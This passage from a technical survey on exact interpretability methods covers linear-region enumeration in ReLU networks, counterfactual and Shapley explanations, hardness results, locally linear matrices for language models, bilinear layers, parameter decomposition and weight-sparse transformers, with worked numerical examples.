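One way to list the regions is to move from each to its neighbours. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) start from any input, compute its pattern and write down the inequalities. They then reverse one inequality, which corresponds to switching one neuron on or off, and use a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new set. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities, or shows that no solution exists. If a solution exists, there is a region on the other side of that boundary, and they add it to a queue of regions to visit. The search ends when the queue is empty.

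Most of the inequalities that define a region are redundant. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a single hidden layer of 20 neurons divides a square into 91 regions. The region where their search starts has 20 inequalities, but only four of them form its boundary. The other 16 hold automatically when those four do.

A linear program can also detect redundancy. In the region x > 0, y > x, we can test the inequality y > 0 by removing it and minimizing y under the other two. They already prevent y from falling below zero, so y > 0 is redundant. If we instead remove y > x and keep x > 0 and y > 0, then y − x can become as negative as we like, so y > x is a real boundary.

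The walk is harder in deep networks because flipping a neuron in an early layer changes the inequalities for every neuron in later layers. Xu and colleagues therefore work layer by layer. They find the regions of the first layer, then search inside each one for the smaller regions that the next layer divides it into. A network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons had 20 regions after the first layer and 41 after the second.

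Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, walk through all layers at once, assuming that the weights contain no exact coincidences. This assumption excludes only a set of weights with probability zero, but the example network's weights are in that set. Crossing the line y = 0 flips four neurons at once where x > 0, and five where x ≤ 0. A walk that starts at 110110 and flips one neuron at a time between full-dimensional regions therefore reaches only the three regions above that line.

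The other approach is to cut the input space recursively. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, take the neurons of a layer in turn. For each region found so far, a linear program checks whether the neuron's boundary passes through it. If it does, the region splits in two. Inside each finished region the next layer's sums are affine again, so the procedure repeats there. In the example network, h₁ cuts the plane along x = 0 and h₂ cuts both halves along y = 0, while h₃ has the same boundary as h₂ and makes no new cut. In the second layer, only k₁ makes a cut, along y = x in the quadrant where both inputs are positive. This gives the five proper activation regions.

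Before such methods, researchers often estimated the regions by running random inputs through the network and collecting the patterns. Balestriero and LeCun gave both methods the same computing time on single layers of 64 neurons with random weights. With four inputs, sampling found 866 of the 1,107 regions, or 78%. With eight inputs, it found 2,875 of 8,396, or 34%. Sampling finds large regions quickly but misses small ones, and it misses a larger share of the regions as the number of inputs grows.

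A complete list of regions and their formulas can replace the network with a lookup table, which finds the region that contains the input and applies its formula. In *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, Villani and Schoots (2023) build this table as a network with three hidden layers. The new network measures how far an input violates each region's inequalities and adds up the violations, so the total is zero only for the region that contains the input. It then multiplies each total by an infinite weight and subtracts the result from that region's formula, so that only the correct formula contributes to the output. The new network matches the original on every input but computes the output quite differently, so it is another case of perfect behavioural fidelity without mechanistic faithfulness.

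Villani and Schoots also suggest that their algorithm converts any two networks that compute the same function into the same shallow network. The idle neuron is a counterexample, since it adds entries to the table without changing the function.

### Answers to "why" and "why not"

Most people don't need a full list to understand one decision. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) explain single decisions made by networks that control autonomous systems. Their algorithm takes the inequalities that define the region containing the input and adds inequalities that require the chosen action to score higher than every alternative. It then uses linear programs to remove the redundant inequalities and gives the rest as the explanation.

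Suppose a program sounds an alarm whenever the output of the example network is below −1. On the input (2, 3), the output is −2, so the alarm sounds. This input lies in the region where x > 0 and y > x. The output there is −x, so the alarm sounds when x > 1. This condition makes x > 0 redundant, so the explanation is "x > 1 and y > x". It is exact because the alarm sounds for every input that meets these conditions.

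A better explanation would leave out the condition y > x. The input (3, 2) also sets off the alarm, although y is not greater than x. Over the whole plane, the alarm sounds exactly when both inputs are above 1. The condition y > x appears only because a neuron switches at y = x. Woods and colleagues call their explanations minimally complete, but the term applies to the description of one region, not to the decision. A shorter, more general rule may exist, and finding it requires comparing regions.

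To answer "why not the other action?", the algorithm first checks whether that action is possible somewhere in the same region. If it is, the algorithm answers by comparing two linear formulas. In the example, the alarm would have stayed silent if x had been 1 or less. Otherwise, the algorithm tries patterns that differ from the original by one neuron, then by two, and so on, until it finds a region where the network outputs the other action. It then returns the inequalities on which the two regions differ.

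The number of neurons that differ between two regions is a doubtful measure of how close they are. The boundaries of later neurons bend, and Gaines and Bi observe that a path between two regions may have to cross the same boundary several times. The region that differs by the fewest neurons also may not contain the alternative input closest to the original.

Woods and colleagues published code but reported no experiments, and they describe their discussion as purely theoretical. In the worst case, the "why not" search visits every region, and it remains unknown how quickly the search usually ends. It is also unknown how long these explanations are for a trained controller and whether operators find the answers useful.

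### The closest input with a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision. A bank might use one to advise a rejected applicant. Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024) find this change exactly with an algorithm called *PICE* (Polyhedral-complex Informed Counterfactual Explanations). It lists all the linear regions and splits each one wherever the decision changes inside it. It then finds the nearest piece with the desired decision, and the nearest point in that piece. They prove that this point is the closest counterfactual in straight-line distance, if one exists. For the alarm and the input (2, 3), the closest counterfactual is (1, 3), at a distance of 1.

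Listing every region is slow, so a variant called PICE-Fast draws random points around the input and considers only the regions they land in. It can miss the region that holds the closest counterfactual. Villani and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the samples hit every region, and this probability rises with the number of samples. Small regions cause difficulty, as they did for Balestriero and LeCun. If a region fills 0.1% of the sampled box, 1,000 uniform samples miss it 37% of the time. The bound also assumes uniform sampling from a large box, whereas PICE-Fast as described samples from a bell curve centred on the input.

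Villani and colleagues tested the methods on four financial and census datasets, using networks with three layers of seven neurons. The table gives average results for Adult (census data on income) and for loans from Lending Club. PICE (Plausible) considers only regions that contain data points. The popular earlier method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell searches by numerical optimisation and ignores the regions.

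| Method | Adult: time (s) | Adult: distance | Lending: time (s) | Lending: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICE | 63.5 | 0.064 | 41.8 | 0.015 |
| PICE-Fast | 0.71 | 0.507 | 0.67 | 4.528 |
| PICE (Plausible) | 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| Wachter | 0.28 | 0.687 | 0.009 | 0.087 |

PICE found much closer counterfactuals than the optimisation method, which shows how far an approximate answer can be from the true minimum even in a network with 21 neurons. PICE-Fast lost most of this advantage on Adult and did far worse than the optimisation method on the loan data. PICE (Plausible) matched the exact distances on both datasets in under a second. It isn't guaranteed to do so on other datasets, but this result suggests that the choice of regions matters more than their number.

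Xu and colleagues had already described a way to keep the guarantee without listing every region. Their search starts in the input's own region and moves outwards, keeping track of the closest counterfactual found so far. It can stop once it has visited every region within that counterfactual's distance of the input, because any counterfactual in the remaining regions would be further away.

The closest possible counterfactual is not always good advice. PICE's counterfactuals lie on the decision boundary, so an applicant who follows one slightly inaccurately may be rejected again. When Villani and colleagues sampled points very close to the counterfactuals for the Adult dataset, only 50% had the desired outcome. Moving each counterfactual slightly past the boundary raised this to 99%.

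The closest point can also lie partway between two categories, such as two occupations, because the distance treats every input as a plain number. On the loan data, PICE changed 64 features on average. A sparse variant changed only three, but it found a counterfactual in just 87% of cases, and the average distance was 2.13, compared with 0.015 for PICE.

### Exact Shapley values inside one region

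Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features. They compare the input with a background input, or with an average over many. One replaces the background values with the real ones, feature by feature, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Computing this exactly usually takes too long, so most software estimates it, but for a linear function αx + β there is a short formula. If E[xᵢ] is the mean of feature i over the background inputs, then

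φᵢ = αᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

Villani and Schoots apply this formula inside a region, provided that the input and all background inputs lie in it. Once the region's formula and the background mean are known, the values take almost no time to compute.

That condition is too weak for the usual definition of Shapley values, which also uses the network's outputs on mixtures of the input and the background. Take the region x > 0, y > x again, with the input (1, 2) and the background (3, 4). Both lie in the region, where α = (−1, 0), so the formula assigns 2 to x and 0 to y. But the mixture (3, 2) lies outside, in a region where the output is −y. The output is −3 at the background, −1 at (1, 4), −2 at (3, 2) and −1 at the input. Changing x from its background value to its input value therefore adds 2 to the output if x is changed first and 1 if it is changed second. Changing y adds 1 if it is changed first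 and 0 if second. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 1.5 for x and 0.5 for y. The formula is exact if all the mixtures also lie in the region.

Even then, values computed with a background from one region can only explain how the applicant differs from others whom the network scores with the same formula. People normally choose the background from the whole dataset, to learn why the applicant's score differs from the average.

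### Exact inequalities without concepts

All these methods guarantee that each region's formula gives the network's output for every input in that region, and that the inequalities specify exactly where the formula applies. On a computer, this holds only up to rounding error, so Gaines and Bi relax their inequalities slightly when they test for boundaries.

The guarantee does not ensure that a reader can interpret the formula or the inequalities, because both refer to raw inputs. If the inputs are income and savings, a condition such as "income exceeds twice savings" makes sense. If they are pixels, each inequality involves a weighted sum of every pixel. Sattelberg and colleagues drew the formula for a handwritten digit as a picture with one weight per pixel. It resembled a simple saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive, and no part of the formula identified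 a loop or a stroke.

Gaines and Bi show that in a network with d inputs, the average region has at most 2d boundaries, whatever the network's width and depth. This partly addresses Woods and colleagues' worry that explanations will lengthen as networks gain neurons, since every neuron contributes an inequality. In Gaines and Bi's experiments with four inputs, the average was 7.3 boundaries for one layer of 16 neurons and 7.9 for four such layers, although the number of regions rose from about 2,500 to over 600,000. In three networks trained on real data, however, the regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d boundaries.

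The number of inputs is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of neurons. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the upper bound on the average number of boundaries per region is 1,568. Each boundary has 784 weights, so a region with 1,568 boundaries needs about 1.2 million numbers to describe them.

Shorter descriptions of a region exist, but they don't always describe it accurately. Woods and colleagues suggest listing its corners, which would give a range for each input. They estimate that a region with d inputs has at most 2ᵈ corners, but a region with two inputs can be a hexagon, which has six corners instead of at most four. Many regions are also unbounded, and their corners don't fully describe them. The region x > 0, y > x, for example, has a single corner, at the origin. Villani and Schoots instead draw the smallest box around each region, and acknowledge that these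 boxes become less faithful as the number of inputs grows. If x and y can't exceed 10, the smallest box around the region x > 0, y > x is the square from 0 to 10, and the network uses a different formula in half of that square.

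## How far exact region explanations can reach

A network's list of linear regions can be too long for any computer to produce. Even when a computer can produce the list, it may be useless to a reader. For example, a computer can quickly list the regions of a network with two inputs and 4,000 regions, but few people would learn much from reading 4,000 formulas. If a network has 784 inputs and only one region, its single formula still has 784 weights.

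### Bounds on the number of regions

A network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, because each neuron is either on or off. Most of these patterns never occur when the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. The tenth line crosses each of the nine earlier lines at most once, so it passes through at most ten regions and splits each of them in two. Adding up the splits, m lines make at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, which is 529 for 32 neurons.

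Inside each of these regions the second layer also draws straight lines, so the counts for successive layers multiply. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, restate a general bound of this kind that Montúfar derived in 2017:

number of regions ≤ ∏ₗ Σⱼ C(nₗ, j), with j running from 0 to dₗ.

Here nₗ is the number of neurons in hidden layer l, C(nₗ, j) is the number of ways to choose j of them, and dₗ is the smallest of the number of inputs and the widths of all layers up to l. For two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, every factor is 529, so the bound is 529³, or about 148 million. The cruder bound, 2⁹⁶, is about 8 × 10²⁸.

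Typical networks have far fewer regions than even the tighter bound allows. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied the average number of regions over random weights. For N neurons and d inputs, with N much larger than d, they argue that the average is about

Nᵈ / d!

whatever the depth. For the network above, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608. They proved a bound of the same form, up to a constant, on the average number of regions per unit of volume. The reason is easiest to see with a single input. A new region starts only where some neuron switches on or off, so a neuron that creates many regions has to switch many times as the input increases. Its weighted sum must then either swing widely or have a bias that falls exactly within a narrow range of oscillation. Random weights rarely produce either, and training seems to have difficulty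 learning them.

The constant in the theorem could grow during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in trained networks. They trained the network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random yes-or-no labels for 5,000 random points in the plane, a task where extra regions should help. The count started near 4,608 and never rose by more than a small factor.

But the number of inputs is the exponent in this formula. With ten inputs and 1,000 neurons, it gives about 3 × 10²³ regions, and a computer listing a billion per second would need almost nine million years to list them all. The formula doesn't apply to small networks that take images as input, because they have fewer neurons than the image has pixels. Hanin and Rolnick's bound is then 2ᴺ again. For a first layer with 32 neurons, random weights and a 784-pixel image as input, all 2³² on/off patterns occur somewhere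 in the input space, so this layer alone creates about 4.3 billion regions, which later layers can divide further.

### What enumeration has managed

Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024) split the enumeration of regions across many processors in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*. They say that, to their knowledge, they handled larger networks than any earlier enumeration. Their running time grew in proportion to the number of regions, and no method that lists every region can do much better. Using more processors divides the time by at most the number of processors. By Hanin and Rolnick's formula, a network with only 64 neurons and four inputs would have about 700,000 regions.

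Enumerating regions remains practical if the explanation only has to hold on part of the input space. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions for networks that classify handwritten digits, but only on planes through the origin and two training images. Their count is exact on each plane but doesn't cover the rest of the input space. Computing the region around a single input also takes little time, even in a large ReLU network.

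Gaines and Bi prove that regions are also closer together than their number suggests. In a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons, any region can be reached from any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ boundaries. For three layers of 32 neurons, the limit is 35,937 crossings, whether the network has two inputs or 784. This is encouraging for searches that start from one decision and look for a nearby region with a different outcome, although the theorem doesn't show how to find a short path quickly.

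### Why counting is hard

Stargalla and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can quickly count the regions of every network, even if it avoids listing them. Their results use two classes of problem, NP and #P. NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and #P contains problems that ask how many such solutions there are. A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class.

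Counting a network's regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six definitions of a region. Earlier work had shown that it is #P-hard to count the cells that a set of planes divides a space into. Stargalla and colleagues prove the result by turning each plane into a neuron, so that the network's regions are exactly these cells.

With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region. This holds for the four definitions that depend only on the network's function. The proof converts a logic puzzle into a network. Take the puzzle "x₁ is false, and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true", whose only solution is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. If d(x) is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, the corresponding network computes

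ReLU(0.4 − d(x₁) − d(x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)).

The last two terms are penalties for breaking the two conditions. At (0, 1) nothing is subtracted and the output is 0.4. At the other three corners of the square, a penalty of 1 brings the output down to zero. The output is also zero everywhere else except in a small area around (0, 1). For any puzzle without a solution, the output is zero everywhere and the network has a single region. Finding out whether the network has a second region therefore means finding out whether the puzzle can be solved.

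Even a rough estimate of the number of regions is hard to compute. If an algorithm must never overestimate, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate above 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the true number for networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, under the same four definitions. With ten inputs, a fast algorithm might have to return an estimate of one for a network that has 1,025 regions.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that checking whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is easy with one hidden layer but coNP-complete with two or more. In the worst case, the check is then as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution. So if someone offers a smaller ReLU network as an exact explanation of a larger one, verifying that it is exact can be intractable even though both networks are fully known.

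### What hardness means for a trained network

Worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. The networks in the proofs have weights that encode logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on photographs or loan records would produce such weights. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that algorithms designed for trained networks might be faster, since these networks seem to have fewer regions, but they leave the question open.

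Having few regions would not make them easy to count, however. In one of their constructions, a puzzle with n variables and k solutions becomes a network with exactly 1 + k·2ⁿ open connected regions, so counting the regions means counting the solutions, even if k is small.

For people who want the list itself, its length matters more than these theorems, because even a perfect algorithm would have to write out 3 × 10²³ formulas for the network with ten inputs.

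### Why transformers fall outside the theory

The methods so far assume that a network is piecewise linear, which standard language models are not. Three of their components have curved responses:

- Attention computes its weights from the tokens with the softmax function, which uses exponentials, and then multiplies them by vectors that also depend on the tokens.
- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size. For the vector (1, t), this means dividing by a multiple of √(1 + t²), so the result follows a curve as t changes.
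- Many MLP blocks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. One of them is Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its slope changes continuously, so there is no interval on which a single linear formula holds.

Replacing the smooth functions with ReLU would make each MLP block piecewise linear, but the model would still contain attention and normalisation.

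### An exact matrix for one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets a linear formula out of such models by giving up on regions and explaining one input at a time. The method runs the model on a text and records the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation steps and the nonlinear factors in the activation functions. It then treats all of these as constants. In the first section's example, an attention block gave weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to vectors from two earlier tokens. With those weights frozen, the block just adds a fixed mix of the two vectors. Once every nonlinear factor is a constant, only linear steps remain, and the output vector is

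y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ is a matrix that depends on the entire text. There is no added constant, because the models' linear layers have no biases.

Golden tested this on several families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. At 32-bit precision the error was about a millionth of the spread of the output values, which is consistent with rounding.

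The guarantee covers only the text for which the method computed the matrices. With Swish, for example, the frozen formula can be wrong for nearby inputs. At x = 1 the sigmoid is 0.731, so the frozen formula is 0.731x, which is exact at that point. At x = 1.1 the true value is 0.825, but the frozen formula gives 0.804. The tangent line at x = 1 gives 0.824, because it uses the true slope there, 0.928. In a ReLU network, the matrix that reproduces the output also gives the sensitivities to small changes. The frozen matrix here reproduces the output but can give the wrong sensitivities. Olah's memorising feature had the same fault, since it gave the right output but responded wrongly when the input changed a little.

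Golden acknowledges that the matrices would be very different a short distance from the input, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens. That is true for points between tokens, which the model never receives as input. But people also want to know what would have happened if one word had been different, and changing a word changes the attention weights and divisors, so the method has to compute new matrices.

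Reproducing a single output is also a weak test, because different weights can give the same output. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all turn the input (1, 2) into the output 5. If Golden's matrices are informative, it is because they come from the values the model computed. Their accuracy on one text adds little evidence that they are informative.

The matrices are also large, with 3,072 rows and columns, or 9.4 million entries, for each token in Llama 3.2 3B. To read them, Golden splits each matrix into components, ordered by strength, and looks up the tokens closest to each component's input and output directions. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the model's most likely next word was "most". The strongest components' output directions often matched "most" and "one", while their input directions matched words such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with others with no clear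 connection to the text. A few components are easier to read than the full matrix, but they only approximate it.

### Grouping regions by meaning

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) tries to make regions readable by grouping them. The paper studies regions in the activation space of a hidden layer, which it calls polytopes, and identifies each by which neurons in the later layers are on or off. Neighbouring regions differ in whether one neuron is on, so their formulas should usually be similar. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar formulas. They group only the patterns that occur in data, so they don't need a complete list of regions.

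In GPT-2 small, an early language model, some groups corresponded to decimal points in numbers, spans of time, and "http" together with "https". GPT-2's activation function is smooth, so these activation patterns only record whether each neuron is above a threshold and don't define true linear regions. In an image classifier, region boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

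Black and colleagues had less success with another prediction, that scaling an activation vector up or down would change the classifier's answer where boundaries were dense. They saw many changes far from the origin, where boundaries were sparse. They also found that single directions in activation space mostly had one meaning across many regions. They were unsure whether the polytope view was worth its extra complexity.

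Grouping also gives up exactness. In the example network of the previous section, the patterns 110110 and 110010 differ by one neuron, but the output is −x in the first region and −y in the second. If we group them and use the formula −x for both, it is correct where y > x, but on the input (5, 1) it gives −5 while the network gives −1. The two formulas differ by y − x, which is the weighted sum of the neuron that switches, so the error is zero at the boundary and grows without limit further away. Black and colleagues claim only that nearby regions have similar formulas "in expectation", if no neuron has unusually large weights, so we need to measure a group's error as we would for any other approximate explanation.

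## Exact decompositions that do not list regions

We can use algebra to rewrite a network exactly without dividing its inputs into a long list of regions. The result is usually a sum that equals the network's output or its weights. This works for transformers too. But many different sums have the same total (10 is 7 + 3 and also 4 + 6), so an exact total doesn't prove that each term has a meaning of its own.

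### Sums in the residual stream

A transformer's final residual stream is exactly the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. In the first section's example, this sum was (1, 0) + (0, 5) + (4, 0) = (5, 5). If a next token's score is the sum of the two coordinates, the score is 10, of which the embedding contributes 1, the attention block 5 and the MLP block 4.

If we remove the attention block, the score drops to 2, because the MLP block then receives (1, 0) instead of (1, 5) and adds only (1, 0). The three contributions are exact, but the claim that the attention block accounts for half of the score is an interpretation, and a poor one here. Most models also normalise the final stream, so the contributions add up to the score only after we fix the divisor for that input, as Golden's method does.

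Elhage and colleagues take the expansion inside the attention heads. The query–key (QK) part of a head determines how much weight the current token gives to itself and to each earlier token. The output–value (OV) part determines what the head adds to the stream for each token that receives weight. For a model with one attention layer and no MLP block, the scores for the token after position i are

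sᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ.

Here tⱼ records which token is at position j, W_E turns tokens into embeddings, and W_U turns the stream into scores. Softmax turns the numbers tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ Wʰ_QK W_E tⱼ into the weights Aʰᵢⱼ that head h gives to each position j. The formula leaves out biases, normalisation and the encoding of word order.

The first term depends only on the current token, and it often captures word pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Each of the other terms connects an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Suppose a head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The OV part depends only on the earlier and next tokens, so its value for "keep" and "mind" is the same after either phrase, as is its value for "keep" and "bay". Suppose both values are 4. If "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5,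 the head adds 2 to the scores of both words after either phrase. It therefore also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind in trained heads, and the formula shows exactly how they arise.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, the OV table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a database that is far too large for anyone to keep in their head.

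Shorter descriptions of the table are approximate. For example, Elhage and colleagues looked for copying heads, in which a token raises its own score. They used eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales its eigenvectors, which are the directions it only stretches or flips. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. But the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, and its first token still lowers its own score by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and treat the eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof.

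Each extra layer multiplies the number of terms, because a head can pass on the output of earlier heads. If each layer has 12 heads, a path can go through one of them or skip the layer, so two attention layers give 13² = 169 paths from input to output, and six give 4.8 million. MLP blocks are a more serious obstacle, because a ReLU or a smooth activation function applied to a sum doesn't split into separate terms.

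### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is a kind of MLP layer that does allow this expansion. Instead of applying a function such as ReLU, it multiplies two linear functions of the input, entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

For any chosen output direction, the result is xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that we can calculate from the weights alone. If the eigenvectors of Q are eᵢ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and its eigenvalues are λᵢ, then

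xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ · x)².

A layer that computes x₁x₂, for example, has two eigenvectors, one along (1, 1) and one along (1, −1), and the formula becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². On the input (3, 1) this gives 4 − 1 = 3, which matches 3 × 1. The formula holds for every input, and finding it doesn't require running any data through the model. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, which depend on the dataset used to train them and may behave differently on other data.

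Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied the method to toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. In each, they found interpretable low-rank structure, where a few eigenvectors account for most of the computation. An explanation that keeps only those eigenvectors is approximate, and so is any name a researcher gives to one of them. *Weight-based Decomposition* also found that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and noise during training made the eigenvectors easier to interpret. The formula is exact with or without weight decay and noise, so its exactness can't be what makes the eigenvectors interpretable.

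Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform competitively, but a developer has to choose them before training. The eigenvectors also describe only one layer at a time. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial the network computes, so a stack of six can reach degree 64, and no equally simple formula describes the whole stack.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights. In most versions, the parts are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ computes a single weighted sum of its input, v · x, and multiplies the vector u by it. Researchers call v the read direction and u the write direction.

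Different sets of parts can add up to the same weight matrix, as in the small network that computes |x₁ − x₂|. Its first weight matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This matrix has rank one, and it reads x₁ − x₂ and writes along (1, −1). It is also the sum of two rank-one matrices, one that writes only to h₁ and one that writes only to h₂. Both decompositions are exact, but the second separates two computations that never affect the output for the same input. When x₁ is larger, we can shrink or delete the part that writes to h₂ without changing the output.

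*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method in this family, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises it, the method trains components to sum to the original network, with only the few that have the highest attribution scores active on each example. The experiments used toy models, including one with superposition, one with "compressed computation" and one whose representations were spread across layers. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one components and trained a second network to predict which ones are needed for each input. They report that this version recovers the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately and no longer shrinks the learned weights.

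Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the rank-one parts fail to cover. The sum is exact by definition, however good or bad the parts are. For each part and each token, the second network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the part, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. Training multiplies each part by a number between g and 1, called a mask, and minimises a weighted total of five losses:

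- the squared size of Δ;
- the sum of gᵖ over all parts, averaged over tokens, where p is a positive constant, so that each token needs few parts;
- the same sum with each gᵖ multiplied by log₂(1 + the part's total importance in the batch), so that no part is in use too often;
- the divergence between the model's original output and its output under random masks;
- the same divergence under masks that an optimiser has chosen to make it as large as possible.

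In the small network, the second loss is the same for both decompositions, because each uses one part per input. The third loss is lower for the pair. If x₁ is larger in 50 of 100 inputs and smaller in the other 50, the multiplier is log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 for the single matrix and log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 for each matrix in the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this problem in practice, when a part appeared to serve two unrelated computations depending on whether the sum it read was positive or negative.

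The adversarial masks rule out a worse failure, in which the parts form a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. Such a decomposition could have one part for each training example, chosen to produce the right output for that example on its own, plus one more part that makes up the difference from the original weights. The parts would sum exactly to the original weights, and every training output would be correct. But the decomposition would fail as soon as the masks switched on parts that belong to other examples.

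### The largest model decomposed

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts. Fewer than 10,000 of these were in regular use, and each token needed 205 on average. The table gives the model's prediction loss when it runs on the parts, without Δ.

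| Parts in use | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts | 2.72 |
| Parts scaled by random masks | 2.84 |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

With all the parts included, the loss is almost the same as the original model's. The short explanation that people would read, with about 205 parts per token, is clearly worse. Its loss is 2.94, which the original model had reached after only 12% of its training.

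The results are worse in adversarial tests. When an optimiser had 20 steps to find harmful masks for the supposedly unimportant parts, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, but it rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of these parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an optimiser can exploit small amounts of random interference that never add up in normal use. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

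One of their case studies shows that whether an explanation succeeds can depend on the test. The model predicts a closing bracket after the text "< u , v". A set of 14 parts reproduces this prediction when the other parts are absent, but fails completely when an adversary can switch the others back on. Bushnaq and colleagues call the set a very incomplete account that still picks out some core pathways. When they removed two of its parts from the original model, the probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.046.

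They also edited the model by hand, redirecting the output of a part that is active at the start of emoticons towards the letter "o" so that the model would predict surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they picked a favourable case. Labels were less reliable than interventions. The automatic labelling method did not detect that at least two parts in an attention layer mostly respond to the tokens just after the start of a text.

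A more recent method, in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), describes each part by its read direction v_c, its write direction u_c and its causal importance function g_c. It reconstructs a matrix's output as Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c. The formula makes explicit that the explanation includes a learned rule for when each part counts, which isn't in the original weights.

### Networks trained to be legible

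Developers can train a network whose parts are easier to follow, instead of looking for better parts in an ordinary network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by forcing most weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has few connections. The researchers then deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on each simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar prediction loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the tasks depended on those circuits.

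Here the network is its own exact description, and the small circuits approximate it. In the experiments, including more connections could make a circuit as accurate as desired. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study of single weights, found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had their own explanations, far more than in dense models.

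Fixing most of a network's weights at zero makes it less capable, because it then has fewer ways to fit its training data than a dense network of the same size. The later study describes weight-sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability". The comparison of circuit sizes doesn't show this reduction in capability, because it matches models by loss and not by size.

Weight-sparse models might still help to explain an existing dense model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training the two together, with linear maps called bridges that convert the activations of one into those of the other. A mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. This shows a form of behavioural fidelity, but not whether the sparse layers use the same mechanism as the dense ones they replace.

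### Are ordinary neurons already legible?

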